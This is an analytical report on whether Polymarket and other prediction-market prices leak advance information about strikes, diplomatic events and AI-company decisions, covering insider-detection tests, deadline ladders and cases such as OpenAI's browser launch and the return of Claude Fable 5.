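Gómez-Cram and three colleagues tested which accounts made more money than luck would explain, using data on 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. For each account, they kept the event, price, size and time of every trade but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold in each event, and they repeated this 10,000 times. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulated ones.

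About 3.1% of accounts (54,477) passed. Some accounts without any skill will pass a test like this, so the better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed did so again on events the researchers had set aside. The comparable figure for mutual fund managers is about 10%. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram argues that an informed minority, rather than the wisdom of the crowd, makes prediction markets accurate.

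A bettor who reads basketball injury news quickly can pass the test just as a corrupt official can, so an account classed as "skilled" may not belong to an insider. An insider who bets on only one event always fails, because there are only two possible directions and about half of the random histories match the real one. An account needs at least five winning events before chance alone would match its record less than 5% of the time, and the main analysis requires ten. The test therefore classed three suspicious accounts that had bet on Maduro as lucky, including the one that matches the indictment.

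To catch such accounts, Gómez-Cram and colleagues added a separate rule. It flags accounts that were opened in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped once it resolved, and had at least $1,000 each in volume and profit. This rule, not the test of skill, produced their list of 1,950 suspected insiders, whose average profit was about $15,000 and median profit about $2,800.

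These accounts' net buying strongly predicted the outcome, with a t-statistic of 8.65 (anything above about 2 is usually taken as more than chance). But the rule includes only profitable accounts, so this was almost bound to happen. More interestingly, their buying also predicted the next price change, though with a t-statistic of only 2.54.

Nechepurenko lists others who would fit the rule, such as newcomers attracted by a big news story, bots built for one event, and regular traders who open a new account for each bet to protect their privacy. Nobody has published how many of the 1,950 were insiders. Whether an account fits can also depend on how the seven days are counted. Van Dyke opened his account eight days before the raid, so he seems to qualify only if the count starts with his first bet, on 27 December.

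### Longshots that win too often

The third method needs no information about the trader. In its April 2026 study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective defined a longshot bet as one in which a single wallet spends at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of $0.35 or less. It found 66,425 such bets in the 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026.

| Longshot bets on | Share that won |
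|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Politicians' speeches | 23.6% |
| Military and defense | 51.8% |

Bets at these prices should win at most 35% of the time, but the military bets won much more often. In five of the six two-hour periods before these markets closed, more longshots won than lost.

This is the most striking of the three findings and the easiest to misread, because the bets are not independent. One strike can settle several contracts and make dozens of bets win. For example, if 11 people bet on a strike that happens, and one person bets on each of ten strikes that don't, 52% of the bets win even though only one of the 11 strikes happens. The study does not report the win rate per event.

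The timing result has a similar problem. When a contract closes early because the event has happened, every Yes bet from its last hours wins, whether or not the buyer knew anything. The Collective also counts back from when a market resolved, which in the Maduro case was almost three hours after the announcement, so the final hours can include bets by people who had read the news.

The Collective also mentions an innocent explanation, that the public may underestimate the chance of military action, as it underestimated Trump in 2024. It responds that success is concentrated in a few wallets. Among wallets that placed longshot bets on decisions by governments, armies and central banks, 18% won at least 90% of those bets, compared with 11% for elections and similar votes. A wallet that made one lucky bet also has a perfect record, so only the seven-point difference needs explaining.

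### What was visible at the time

Most of these methods rely on information that arrives too late for a warning. Mitts and Ofir's score and the rule behind the 1,950 accounts both include the trader's profit, and the test of skill needs the results of many events. The definition of a longshot bet is the exception, since anyone can apply it while a market is open.

Van Dyke's purchase on the evening of 1 January cost about $5,500 at his average price. If he completed it within an hour, it met the definition more than a day before Trump's post, which is far more warning than the price gave. An observer could also have seen that the account was new and had bet only on Venezuela.

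How often such an alarm is right depends on how many accounts lost, and the lists of suspects leave those out. For a rough calculation with invented proportions, suppose that half of the 1,950 accounts were insiders who always won and half were lucky gamblers who had paid an average of $0.20 a share. At that price about one gambler in five would win, so about 4,900 must have bet for 975 to win. Someone watching live would have seen all 4,900 gamblers and the 975 insiders, so about one alarm in six would have come from an insider and one in three would have come true.

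The terms of a contract also affect how much its trading reveals. Van Dyke's contract covered only whether Maduro would go by the end of January. Before an earlier US strike on Iran, on Saturday 21 June 2025, Polymarket had a contract for each day, which made the pattern of bets more informative. The Collective found one longshot bet in the Thursday and Friday contracts combined, but 19 longshot bets on a strike, worth $164,292, in the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts. Most of the 19 were placed in the hours before the attack. The prices of all three contracts also jumped together hours ahead, and the eight wallets that placed the winning longshots made $1.8 million. An outsider could have concluded that somebody expected a strike on Saturday.

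Israel had been striking Iran in the weeks before, so traders were already nervous. The Collective chose this case knowing how it ended, and it does not say how often prices jumped like this when no strike followed.

Contracts with narrow dates probably also attract insiders, because winning bets on them pay more. Among 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, those that named an exact day traded at an average of $0.10, and those that covered more than a week at $0.43. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet earned about $9,000 on an exact day and about $1,300 on the longer period.

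### Copying an insider

Other traders can follow a suspicious wallet as soon as it buys. The Collective reports that some AI bots look for signs of insider trading and alert their users to join in, and that online groups track unusual bets in real time. The Collective gives no measured example of a copied trade. The jump to $0.22 on 2 January came 42 minutes after Van Dyke's last purchases, which is consistent with copying, but another insider or one large order could also have caused it. Suspected insiders' buying also predicts the next price change, but this could reflect either copying or continued buying by the same accounts.

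Bots that copy trades could make warnings better or worse. A purchase too small to move the price becomes visible if a hundred bots copy it. But if the first buyer was only guessing, the copied trades make it look as if a hundred people knew something.

An enemy could follow the same wallets. The CFTC's chairman said the bets on Maduro had endangered national security and US service members, according to Fortune. Other armies can watch Polymarket for signs of threats, as the article in the US Army bulletin proposed. None of the studies described here reports a military acting on such a bet, so the danger is still hypothetical.

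A target could plausibly use such bets as a warning, because it can tolerate many false alarms. A president's bodyguards lose little by moving him to another house for a night, so a signal that is right one time in six, or even one in twenty, could be worth acting on. But if the target responds to such weak signals, an attacker could open a few new wallets and place false bets to wear the defenders out or mislead them about the date. The June 2025 strike on Iran used decoy bombers, and decoy bets would be much cheaper.

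## What Polymarket prices showed before 208 events

The bets on Maduro and Iran attracted attention because they won, so they are weak evidence of how often prices rise before an event. A fair test takes every event of a given kind, regardless of how the price moved beforehand, and checks the price at fixed times before each one. Fan and colleagues did this for Polymarket's contracts on geopolitical conflicts up to September 2026.

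### Dating the events

The researchers started with 3,686 contracts and kept those that had resolved to Yes and that a single news report could settle, such as a report that a strike had taken place. They counted contracts settled by the same occurrence as one event. They then kept only events that marked a beginning or turning point and whose timing matters to the hour, leaving out elections, official statements and anything scheduled in advance. This left 256 events.

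An AI agent searched twice for the first public report of each event. Where the two answers disagreed, the agent searched a third time with both answers available, and either chose one or found an earlier report. The researchers checked the first 200 events by hand. They dropped 47 events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market's record, and one whose contract was on whether something would not happen, which left 208.

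As a check, they used these times to work out how each contract should have resolved, and 98% of the answers matched Polymarket's resolutions. This check would expose a wrong date but rarely a wrong hour, because the deadlines are days apart.

The comparison group was 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, including the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. Traders know the dates of these decisions in advance.

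### Prices at fixed times

For each event, Fan and colleagues followed the most-traded contract among those that resolved to Yes. They counted a price of $0.50 or more as a correct prediction. The last column of the table covers the 126 events for which the two searches agreed within six minutes.

| Time before the first public report | All events: price at $0.50 or more | Best-dated events: price at $0.50 or more |
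|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 47% |
| 1 day | 56% | 61% |
| 6 hours | 64% | 67% |
| 1 minute | 78% | 75% |

For the central-bank decisions, the share was 98% a week ahead and 100% a day ahead. But the two groups differ in more than their dates, because central banks usually hint at what they will do and each meeting has only a few plausible outcomes.

The percentages for geopolitical events exclude events whose contract had not yet opened. A week ahead, the main contract was trading for 132 of the 208 events, and about 57 of those contracts were priced at $0.50 or more. If the other 76 events count as misses, recall falls from 43% to 27%. Counting them all as misses is slightly too strict, because a less popular contract on the same event may already have been open.

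Prices also seem to have moved a lot in the last hours before the first report, but some of that movement may come from dating errors. If the agent missed an early report, a price reacting to it would seem to have anticipated the news. For 157 of 353 contracts, the price had settled near certainty a median of three hours before the recorded time of the first report. Among the best-dated events, the share priced at $0.50 or more rose by only eight percentage points in the last six hours, compared with 14 for all events. One minute before the report, about a fifth of the events were still priced below $0.50.

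### Talks and strikes

The day before the first report, the median price was $0.97 for the 61 talks, meetings and calls, $0.76 for the 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures, and $0.32 for the 49 military strikes and the 22 ceasefires.

Governments usually make it known that they are arranging a meeting, so the high prices before talks probably reflect public news more than inside information. Attacks may be harder to predict because attackers want surprise. Ceasefires may be hard to predict because the parties often bargain until the last hours and may not themselves know the day before whether they will agree.

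Part of the gap could have come from differences between the contracts, such as longer deadlines or more trading. After adjusting for these, Fan and colleagues still found that prices were $0.37 higher before talks than before strikes, with a 95% interval from $0.24 to $0.48. They found no sign that prices moved earlier in contracts with more trading, so more trading alone may not produce earlier warnings.

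Bond markets also tended to underestimate the risk of war before it broke out, according to a 2017 study by Thomas Chadefaux that Fan and colleagues cite.

### Splitting "whether" from "when"

A contract's price also depends heavily on its deadline. One day before the first report, the median price was $0.10 for contracts expiring within a day after the event, and $0.78 for those expiring at least 90 days after it. Many traders expected these events, but not so soon.

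Prices before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 show how to separate the two judgments. Polymarket had listed contracts with many different deadlines. On 21 February, the one for a strike by 28 February stood at $0.20, the one for 31 March at $0.63 and the one for 31 December at $0.75.

A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the last price gives the probability of a strike at any time before the end of the year, which is 75%. Subtracting each price from the next gives the probability for each period. Dividing those by 0.75 shows when traders expected the strike if it came at all:

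| Period | Probability of a strike in this period | Share of the 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 21–28 February | 20% | 27% |
| March | 43% | 57% |
| April–December | 12% | 16% |
| No strike by 31 December | 25% | |

Traders thought a strike was likely, most probably in March, but gave only a one-in-five chance to the week in which it happened. That was still a much better forecast than spreading the 75% evenly over the remaining days of the year, which would have given that week about 3%.

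Of the 25 contracts open that day, seven expired before the strike and 18 resolved to Yes. All seven that expired were priced below $0.50, but so were ten of the 18 that resolved to Yes, so accuracy was 60% and recall was 44%. Both figures depend on how many short deadlines Polymarket listed, which is a good reason to count events instead of contracts.

The prices were misleading in the other direction too. On 14 January, the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached $0.78, and it resolved to No. The contract for 28 February stood near $0.60 on 30 January and at $0.07 the day before the strike. That drop need not mean traders had become less worried in the last week. If the daily chance of a strike had stayed constant from 21 February, the price would have fallen to about $0.05 because so little time remained. Someone who relied on the contract with the next deadline would have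 expected a strike six weeks too early, then thought one unlikely the day before it happened. The new wallets described in the previous section bought in the hours that followed.

Dates read from other ladders were no more accurate. For 50 events, Fan and colleagues took the market's predicted date to be the first deadline whose contract was priced at $0.50 or more one day before the event. No deadline qualified for eight events. For the other 42, the predicted date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and only 11 were within three days of it. There had also been false alarms in 21 of 57 cases, where a contract with an earlier deadline was priced at $0.50 or more on at least one day but expired before the event happened.

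### How much of the information concerned timing

To measure this across all ladders, Fan and colleagues scored prices by the logarithm of the probability that they had given to what then happened. Doubling that probability gains one bit. The score splits exactly into a part for whether and a part for when, because the probabilities multiply. In the simplified Iran example:

$$\log_2 0.20 = \log_2 0.75 + \log_2 0.27$$

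The first term on the right scores the judgment that a strike would come, and the second scores the judgment about its date.

They then compared each part with a forecast that lacked that kind of information. To predict whether an event would happen, the forecast used the share of similar ladders whose event had happened. To predict when, it gave every day the same chance. On 21 February, the timing part of the Iran prices beat the equal-chance forecast by about 2.7 bits, because traders put 27% on the right week and the equal-chance forecast would have put 4% on it.

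Most days were far less informative. The researchers scored 282 ladders once a day, for a total of 12,573 observations, which they call ladder-days. On average, prices carried 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. This means they gave the right answer about 19% more probability than the comparison did on the first question and about 3% more on the second. Only about one eighth of the information concerned timing.

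The timing gain is also uncertain, with an interval that includes zero. The one-eighth figure partly reflects the scoring method, which sets the timing part to zero whenever no event follows, as on two thirds of the ladder-days. On the remaining third, the timing gain was 0.11 bits, which is still small.

On Polymarket, 96% of the timing information came on days when prices already implied that the event was more likely than not. When the overall probability was below 20%, the dates implied by prices were less accurate than spreading the probability evenly across the possible dates.

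### Accounts that bet on dates

Traders nonetheless made and lost more money on dates than on whether events would happen. Suppose someone bought a share in the 28 February contract on 21 February for $0.20 and collected $1. Fan and colleagues' method attributes about $0.07 of the $0.80 profit to betting that a strike would come and $0.73 to betting that it would come so soon. They applied this method to 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts and found that gains and losses added up to $836 million from timing and $662 million from betting on whether events would happen.

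The researchers estimate that 7% to 11% of the accounts that had bet on dates in at least ten ladders were skilled at timing. Accounts that did well in the earlier half of the ladders were more than twice as likely as others to do well in the later half.

Fan and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get warnings by following such accounts. They checked whether purchases during the previous 24 hours helped to predict an event within one or three days, separately for new accounts, accounts skilled at timing, the largest accounts and everyone else. No group's purchases improved on forecasts from current prices alone. For the three-day forecast, prices alone ranked a day that came before an event above one that didn't 93.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% when purchases were added.

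This is difficult to reconcile with *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, published by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) in August 2026. It describes wallets that it calls Orcas and treats as potential insiders. These wallets earned an average return of 132% on military contracts, while large traders and bots lost 1% to 2%. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and bots bought heavily into positions that Orcas had already taken.

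Both findings could be right. If bots copy a suspicious purchase within minutes, the price soon reflects the information behind it, and the purchase adds nothing further. Fan and colleagues also took readings only once a day, at midnight, so a burst of buying a few hours before a strike could fall between two readings. ACDC describes trading around two strikes that happened, while the test of purchases also covers the many days when nothing followed.

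### Warnings for the next seven days

An event followed within seven days on 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days, or 3.9%. Fan and colleagues compared two ways of producing a warning for the coming week. One uses only the contract with the earliest deadline at least seven days away. The other uses the whole ladder to estimate the probability for exactly seven days.

The difference matters when the deadline does not match the period. Suppose that on 21 February a reader had only the three Iran contracts above and wanted the chance of a strike by 7 March. The next deadline was 31 March, and that contract's price of $0.63 overstates the chance for 7 March. The prices implied an 80% chance of no strike by the end of February and a 37% chance of none by the end of March. If that chance fell by the same proportion each day in March, it was 67% on 7 March, so the chance of a strike by then was only 33%.

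| Warning rule | Events caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Single contract at $0.50 or more | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Whole ladder at 50% or more | 18.8% | 44.5% |
| Single contract, level set to catch half | 50% | 21.1% |
| Whole ladder, level set to catch half | 50% | 26.5% |

The last row covers about 930 warnings, of which about 250 were right and 680, or almost three in four, were wrong. These warnings were nearly seven times as likely to be right as warnings issued on random days. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did worse than the simple reading.

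These figures count days, so an alarm that stays on from Monday to Friday counts as five warnings. The ladders also come from only 45 conflicts or confrontations, and a few long crises may dominate the results. Finally, the test leaves out events that no Polymarket contract described.

### A score for leaked information

Nechepurenko's information leakage score instead measures the share of a contract's total price move that came before the news, as in the invented theft in the first section. For contracts with a deadline, Nechepurenko takes the pre-news price one minute before the event became public. A negative score means the price moved away from the eventual outcome before the news.

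*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) calculates the score for the contract "US forces enter Iran by April 30", on which people traded $269 million. The contract opened at $0.250 on 18 March and was at $0.335 just before US special forces entered Iran on 3 April, in an operation involving an F-15E aircraft. The score is therefore (0.335 − 0.250)/(1 − 0.250), or 0.113, so about 11% of the move from the opening price to $1 came before the news.

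The result depends heavily on the time chosen. Using the price an hour before the contract resolved on 9 April, which was close to zero, gives −0.331. The price had collapsed after the event because traders doubted that the operation counted as an entry under the contract's wording. It averaged $0.015 on 5 April, and anyone who bought at that price and held until the contract resolved made more than sixty times their money by correctly guessing how Polymarket's rules would apply to an event that was already public.

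Even the score of 0.113 depends heavily on the recorded time of the event. That time is exactly midnight, which suggests that the search found the day but not the hour. Using the average price on 3 April, $0.26, would give a score of about 0.01.

In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Nechepurenko tried to score every suitable contract on military and geopolitical events, company announcements and regulatory decisions. Few survived:

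| After this step | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| At least about $50,000 of trading | 12,708 |
| A program could classify how the contract resolves | 2,375 |
| Dropping contracts that expired without the event | 1,151 |
| An AI search found the event's time with enough confidence | 442 |
| Full price history | 358 |
| Other conditions met, such as an opening price between $0.10 and $0.90 | 88 |
| Score stable when the event's time shifts slightly | 12 |

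The condition on the opening price is needed because the formula exaggerates small moves when a contract opens near certainty. A contract that opens at $0.94 and reaches $0.996 before the news scores 0.93, although it moved less than six cents.

Unclear wording and times explain much of the loss. Nechepurenko gives "strike", "custody" and "out as Supreme Leader" as examples of terms that could fit several moments. When a second AI system repeated the search for a sample of events, it found the same date in 57.8% of cases. Agreement was 79% for military, geopolitical and company events but only 36% for formal regulatory decisions, which can have separate dates for the announcement, the ratification and the moment they take effect. The largest loss, at the first step, also occurred because the program was cautious and left many sports results and counting questions unclassified, as Nechepurenko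 explained in the paper that introduced the score.

The method missed most known cases of suspected insider trading. Only one of 32 contracts from eight publicly reported episodes got a usable score. That contract, on US approval of bitcoin funds, scored 0.012.

Most of the 88 scores were negative, but this does not necessarily mean that traders were misinformed. Suppose a contract opens at $0.40 with 30 days to run, and the event is equally likely on each day. After 25 days without the event, the price should have fallen to about $0.08. If the event then happens, the score is (0.08 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or −0.53, even though every price was reasonable. When Nechepurenko subtracted this expected decline, the median score for formal regulatory decisions since late 2024 rose from −0.21 to −0.02. The median for scheduled regulatory announcements stayed at about −0.8, but it is based on only 14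 contracts, and the two AI searches agreed on the date for only half of the announcements in the sample.

Fan and colleagues largely avoided these problems by discarding contracts that no single report could settle. Their 56% figure therefore applies to events with a clear moment of disclosure, and nobody has measured how prices behave before events without one.

### Accuracy, calibration and intelligence work

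Polymarket advertises 90.4% accuracy a month before resolution, which is consistent with these results because most of its contracts resolve to No. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reported 94% accuracy four hours ahead. Both figures come from the data scientist Alex McCullough, who excluded contracts with extreme probabilities. This makes the test harder, because near-certain contracts are easy to get right. But if the four hours are also counted back from resolution, some of those prices came after the news.

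Calibration is more useful than accuracy, but it doesn't measure recall either. A market is well calibrated if events priced at $0.10 happen about 10% of the time, and likewise at every other price. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a study of about one million questions on Polymarket, Kalshi and two other forecasting sites, which found that prices were well calibrated overall. But if 100 contracts all stay at $0.10 until the news breaks, and ten of the events happen, the market is perfectly calibrated even though its prices gave no warning of any of the ten.

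The same study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. Across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, prices of political contracts were too close to $0.50. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at $0.70 a week before it closed had about an 83% chance of paying out. By the same correction, one priced at $0.30 would have about a 17% chance. Le's political contracts are mostly about elections and government policy, so the correction may not apply to wars.

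Stephen and Raymond Ferris proposed using such prices in intelligence work in *The Market Knows Best*, a 2025 article in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin*. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* goes further and calls trading volume a more agile sensor than traditional methods of warning. It cites the Israeli betting case, in which the account correctly anticipated four military developments and made $150,000. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* points out that a price moved by someone with classified access starts to look like a leak. But strikes, the events military analysts most want to foresee, had a median price of $0.32 the day before. The Atlas Institute (2026), which sees great value in predicting violence early enough to prevent it, concedes that these markets may be less useful in short-term situations.

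A price of $0.32 can be useful to an analyst who had thought a strike almost impossible. Fan and colleagues recommend reading the whole ladder and treating a high price as a sign that an event is likely, not that it is near. Their error rates come from one platform and one subject, so they may not hold elsewhere. Fan and colleagues compared prices only with simple statistical baselines and central-bank decisions, not with the judgments of analysts who had followed the same news. No one has tested whether an intelligence service would learn anything new from the odds.

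## Bets on what AI companies will do

Fan and colleagues could measure how often prices rose before wars because they had hundreds of events to count. Nobody has done the same for AI companies, where the evidence is a handful of cases. Most of these, like the Maduro case, became known because somebody won a suspicious bet. Product launches are a promising place to look for leaks, because a company picks the date in advance and has to tell the staff who prepare for it.

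### OpenAI's browser

OpenAI released its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome on Polymarket. The count comes from the financial data company Unusual Whales, in a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The bets averaged about $23,800 per wallet, a lot for a first bet.

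Thirteen new wallets are unlikely to have made the same bet within two days by coincidence, although one person may own several of them. An outsider could have spotted the pattern while the market was open, but only after several of the wallets had bet, so the warning would have been shorter than 40 hours. Unusual Whales' figures cover the stakes but not the price, so it is unclear whether the price gave any warning. They also don't show how often groups of new wallets bet on a launch date that then passed without a launch.

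The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of the language model GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. One flagged bet concerned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom the board removed in November 2023. Two days later, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, won more than $16,000 and never traded from it again. This is weaker evidence than the browser bets because the board agreed to take Altman back only about two days after the bet, so nobody could have known the outcome when it was placed. Someone close to the talks might have had a good idea of the outcome, but so might someone who followed the news carefully.

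Wired also reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, in the company's words, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI has not published the employee's name or trades, so outsiders cannot connect the dismissal to the 13 wallets. But the dismissal confirms that at least one employee of a leading AI company traded on its confidential information, against company policy.

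### Gemini 3 and Google's search rankings

Every December Google publishes "Year in Search", a list of the people and topics that gained the most searches during the year. In October 2025 Polymarket opened contracts on who would be on it. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using the company's internal data to bet on them under the name AlphaRaccoon. These dates come from the charges and from press accounts:

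| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October | Spagnuolo allegedly opens the internal data, and starts betting the next day |
| November | The account wins over $150,000 on the release date of Gemini 3, Google's AI model |
| 25 November | Google's counting period for the rankings ends |
| 3 December | The account deposits $3 million on Polymarket |
| 4 December | Google publishes the rankings |

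*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, puts Spagnuolo's total stake at $2,754,092 and his profit at about $1.2 million. He asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes Wired, reports that he does not outright deny having used internal information.

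The first bets came seven weeks before publication, when the internal data could still be misleading. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), Spagnuolo allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when the data changed. The Verge reported that Google stopped counting on 25 November. The final ranking did not exist before then, so nobody could have given more than nine days' warning of the actual result.

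The price of the winning contract was no use as a warning. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a blog post written before the charges, puts the market's probability for d4vd at 0.2%. The bet on him was $381, according to the magazine Entrepreneur, and came three hours after Spagnuolo opened the data. At $0.002 a share, $381 would buy about 190,000 shares and pay about $190,000. The blog post also says the account paid about $0.05 a share, but then the bet would have paid only about $7,600, which doesn't fit Entrepreneur's description of it as his most lucrative bet.

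The engineer placed most of the money on bets that particular people would not come top. The Next Web's *A Google engineer used internal search data to bet $2.7m on Polymarket* (2026) lists nearly $1 million against Bianca Censori and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV. If almost all the bets won, the account paid an average of about $0.70 for shares that were certain to pay $1. Bets of that size probably pushed down the prices of the favorites, so an outsider might have learned from the prices that Censori would not win, but not that d4vd would.

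Many people could have made the same bets. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that, according to a Google spokesperson, the tool was open to all employees. The blog post describes a second account that profited from the same contracts, and another that traded only on OpenAI events and was good at predicting launch dates. An AI system built to search Polymarket's records found both accounts.

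The Gemini bets are less well documented. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, but the blog post does not give the times or prices of the bets, and the prosecutors' announcement does not mention them. If the bets were informed, the account had a visible record of winning on Google's secrets two weeks before the search rankings came out. Someone who had noticed that record could have followed the account's December bets. But the screening rule for newly opened accounts would have missed the account, because it was opened in May 2024. The story broke that December, after the account had won (Edelstein, 2026, *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*).

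### The statement on extinction risk

An earlier leak happened on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, a Manifold user had opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

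The May market started at 50%, and traders who had no reason to expect a statement pushed it down to 10%. Within a day, the market's creator was buying Yes, as was a regular user who suspected that a letter was coming but did not know the date. Their bets were tiny, but a purchase of about $3 was enough to make the price spike, and other traders pushed it back down each time. On 23 May a user who had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the release date told two others, and all three bet heavily on Yes.

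The insiders then tried to hide their trading. They filled the comments with jokes to make other users think people were buying for fun, and some agreed not to buy above 55%. The price stayed near 50% for days. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but put the chance of publication by the end of May at only 55%. He bet on Yes for June and July and on No for May, and lost a lot of play money on the May bet. As with the ladders on Polymarket, traders found it easier to tell that something was coming than to tell when.

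The last jump was a reaction to the news. Katja Grace, a researcher who had signed the statement, had heard that it would appear at 10 a.m. British time. She waited until the page was public and then bought, which took the price from 59% to 92% at 10:06. The Center announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30, so dating the news by the tweet would wrongly suggest that the price moved 24 minutes before disclosure.

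The Center had learned of the market a week before publication and asked its creator to delete it. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. When he hid some of the comments instead, users became more curious.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that an early leak could have forced a rushed release, with no press material ready. He accepted that the market might improve people's estimates of whether a letter was coming, but thought that a botched release would leave the public worse informed overall. Manifold argued that such markets can build anticipation, and that a low price might prompt someone to write a statement that nobody had planned. It conceded that the first argument was weak for such a small site, and that the second failed here because the market's creator already knew of the statement.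 Other critics said that learning the news a few days early had very little value, and that people share less after their information has been leaked.

The critics have the better argument in this case, because outsiders could not have done anything useful with ten days' notice of a one-sentence statement. Notice of a dangerous failure would be much more useful, since people could protect themselves. But the problem the critics describe would arise there too, because a company that expects its staff to bet on bad news has a reason to share it with fewer of them.

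### When Claude Fable 5 would return

In June 2026 the contested question was when Anthropic would restore access to Claude Fable 5. The company had released the model to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, from Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

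Polymarket had a deadline ladder on the return. A page on a site that tracks its prices, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, recorded the ladder at 7:44 p.m. Washington time on 24 June, along with the change over the previous day:

| Restored by | Price a day earlier | Price on 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | $0.27 | $0.25 |
| 1 July | $0.28 | $0.65 |
| 31 July | $0.68 | $0.91 |
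| 31 August | $0.75 | $0.93 |
| 31 December | $0.86 | $0.96 |

In one version of the story, the odds jumped from about 15% to 60% within an hour. The daily figures show a large move within a day, six days before the announcement, but they neither confirm nor rule out the one-hour jump.

Most of the move concerned timing. Traders raised the chance that the model would return by the end of the year from 86% to 96%. If it did return by then, the chance that it would do so by 1 July rose from about 33% to 68%. The contract for 26 June hardly changed, so almost all of the probability added for 1 July was for a return between 27 June and 1 July. Access returned on 1 July.

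Public news could explain much of the rise, although this precision might suggest that somebody knew the date. Wired had reported that the talks between Anthropic and the White House were going better now that another co-founder, Tom Brown, had replaced chief executive Dario Amodei in them. *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) summarized that report at 10:24 p.m. on 24 June, less than three hours after Orrery's reading. It is unclear whether the Wired report came before or after the price rise. A trader who read that the talks were going well could reasonably have concluded that two days was too soon and a week was about right.

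Wired's anonymous source was involved in the calls, and someone close to the talks could have told a trader too. But there may have been no final decision to leak. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks before lifting the controls (Fortune, 2026). On 24 June an insider could probably have known only that a deal was close. The jump was therefore most likely a reaction to good news about the talks, some of which may have reached traders before the press. An outsider who treated a price of $0.50 as a warning would have been right, six days ahead.

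Small differences in the deadline mattered. The contract for 30 June stood at $0.41, but under its wording it should have lost, because the government lifted the controls that day and users got the model back the next day. Hardly anyone had traded it, so its price meant little. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* shows the 3 July contract at about $0.24 on 30 June and $0.99 on 1 July. The lower price may be an opening price that few traders had tested rather than a late collapse in confidence, because the price record starts only on the morning of 30 June.

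### Launch dates, capability results and safety failures

The cases differ in how firmly the secret had been settled, in how many people could know it, and in what the price showed:

| Case | Was the outcome settled when people bet? | Who could know | Price before the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's browser | Probably | Staff preparing the launch | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 | Probably | Staff preparing the launch | Unknown |
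| Google's rankings | Only from 25 November | Any employee | 0.2% for the winner |
| Extinction statement | Yes, apart from possible delays | Signatories and organizers | 59%, minutes before |
| Return of Fable 5 | Probably not | Negotiators on both sides | 65%, six days before |

In the first four cases, an organization had made a decision or a calculation, many people could learn of it, and a contract named the exact outcome. Those conditions favor insider trading, but they did not reliably produce a useful price. The clearest price signal came from the Fable 5 contracts, where the outcome was probably still open and the public was following the talks. With so few cases this may be luck, but it fits the results on geopolitical events, where prices were highest before talks that governments had more or less announced.

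A capability result is similar in some ways, since many staff may know a new model's test scores weeks before the public does. But the scores can change during training, as Google's rankings changed during the autumn. A contract also needs to depend on something outsiders can check, such as which company's model tops a public leaderboard on a given date. Such a contract pays only if the company releases the model in time.

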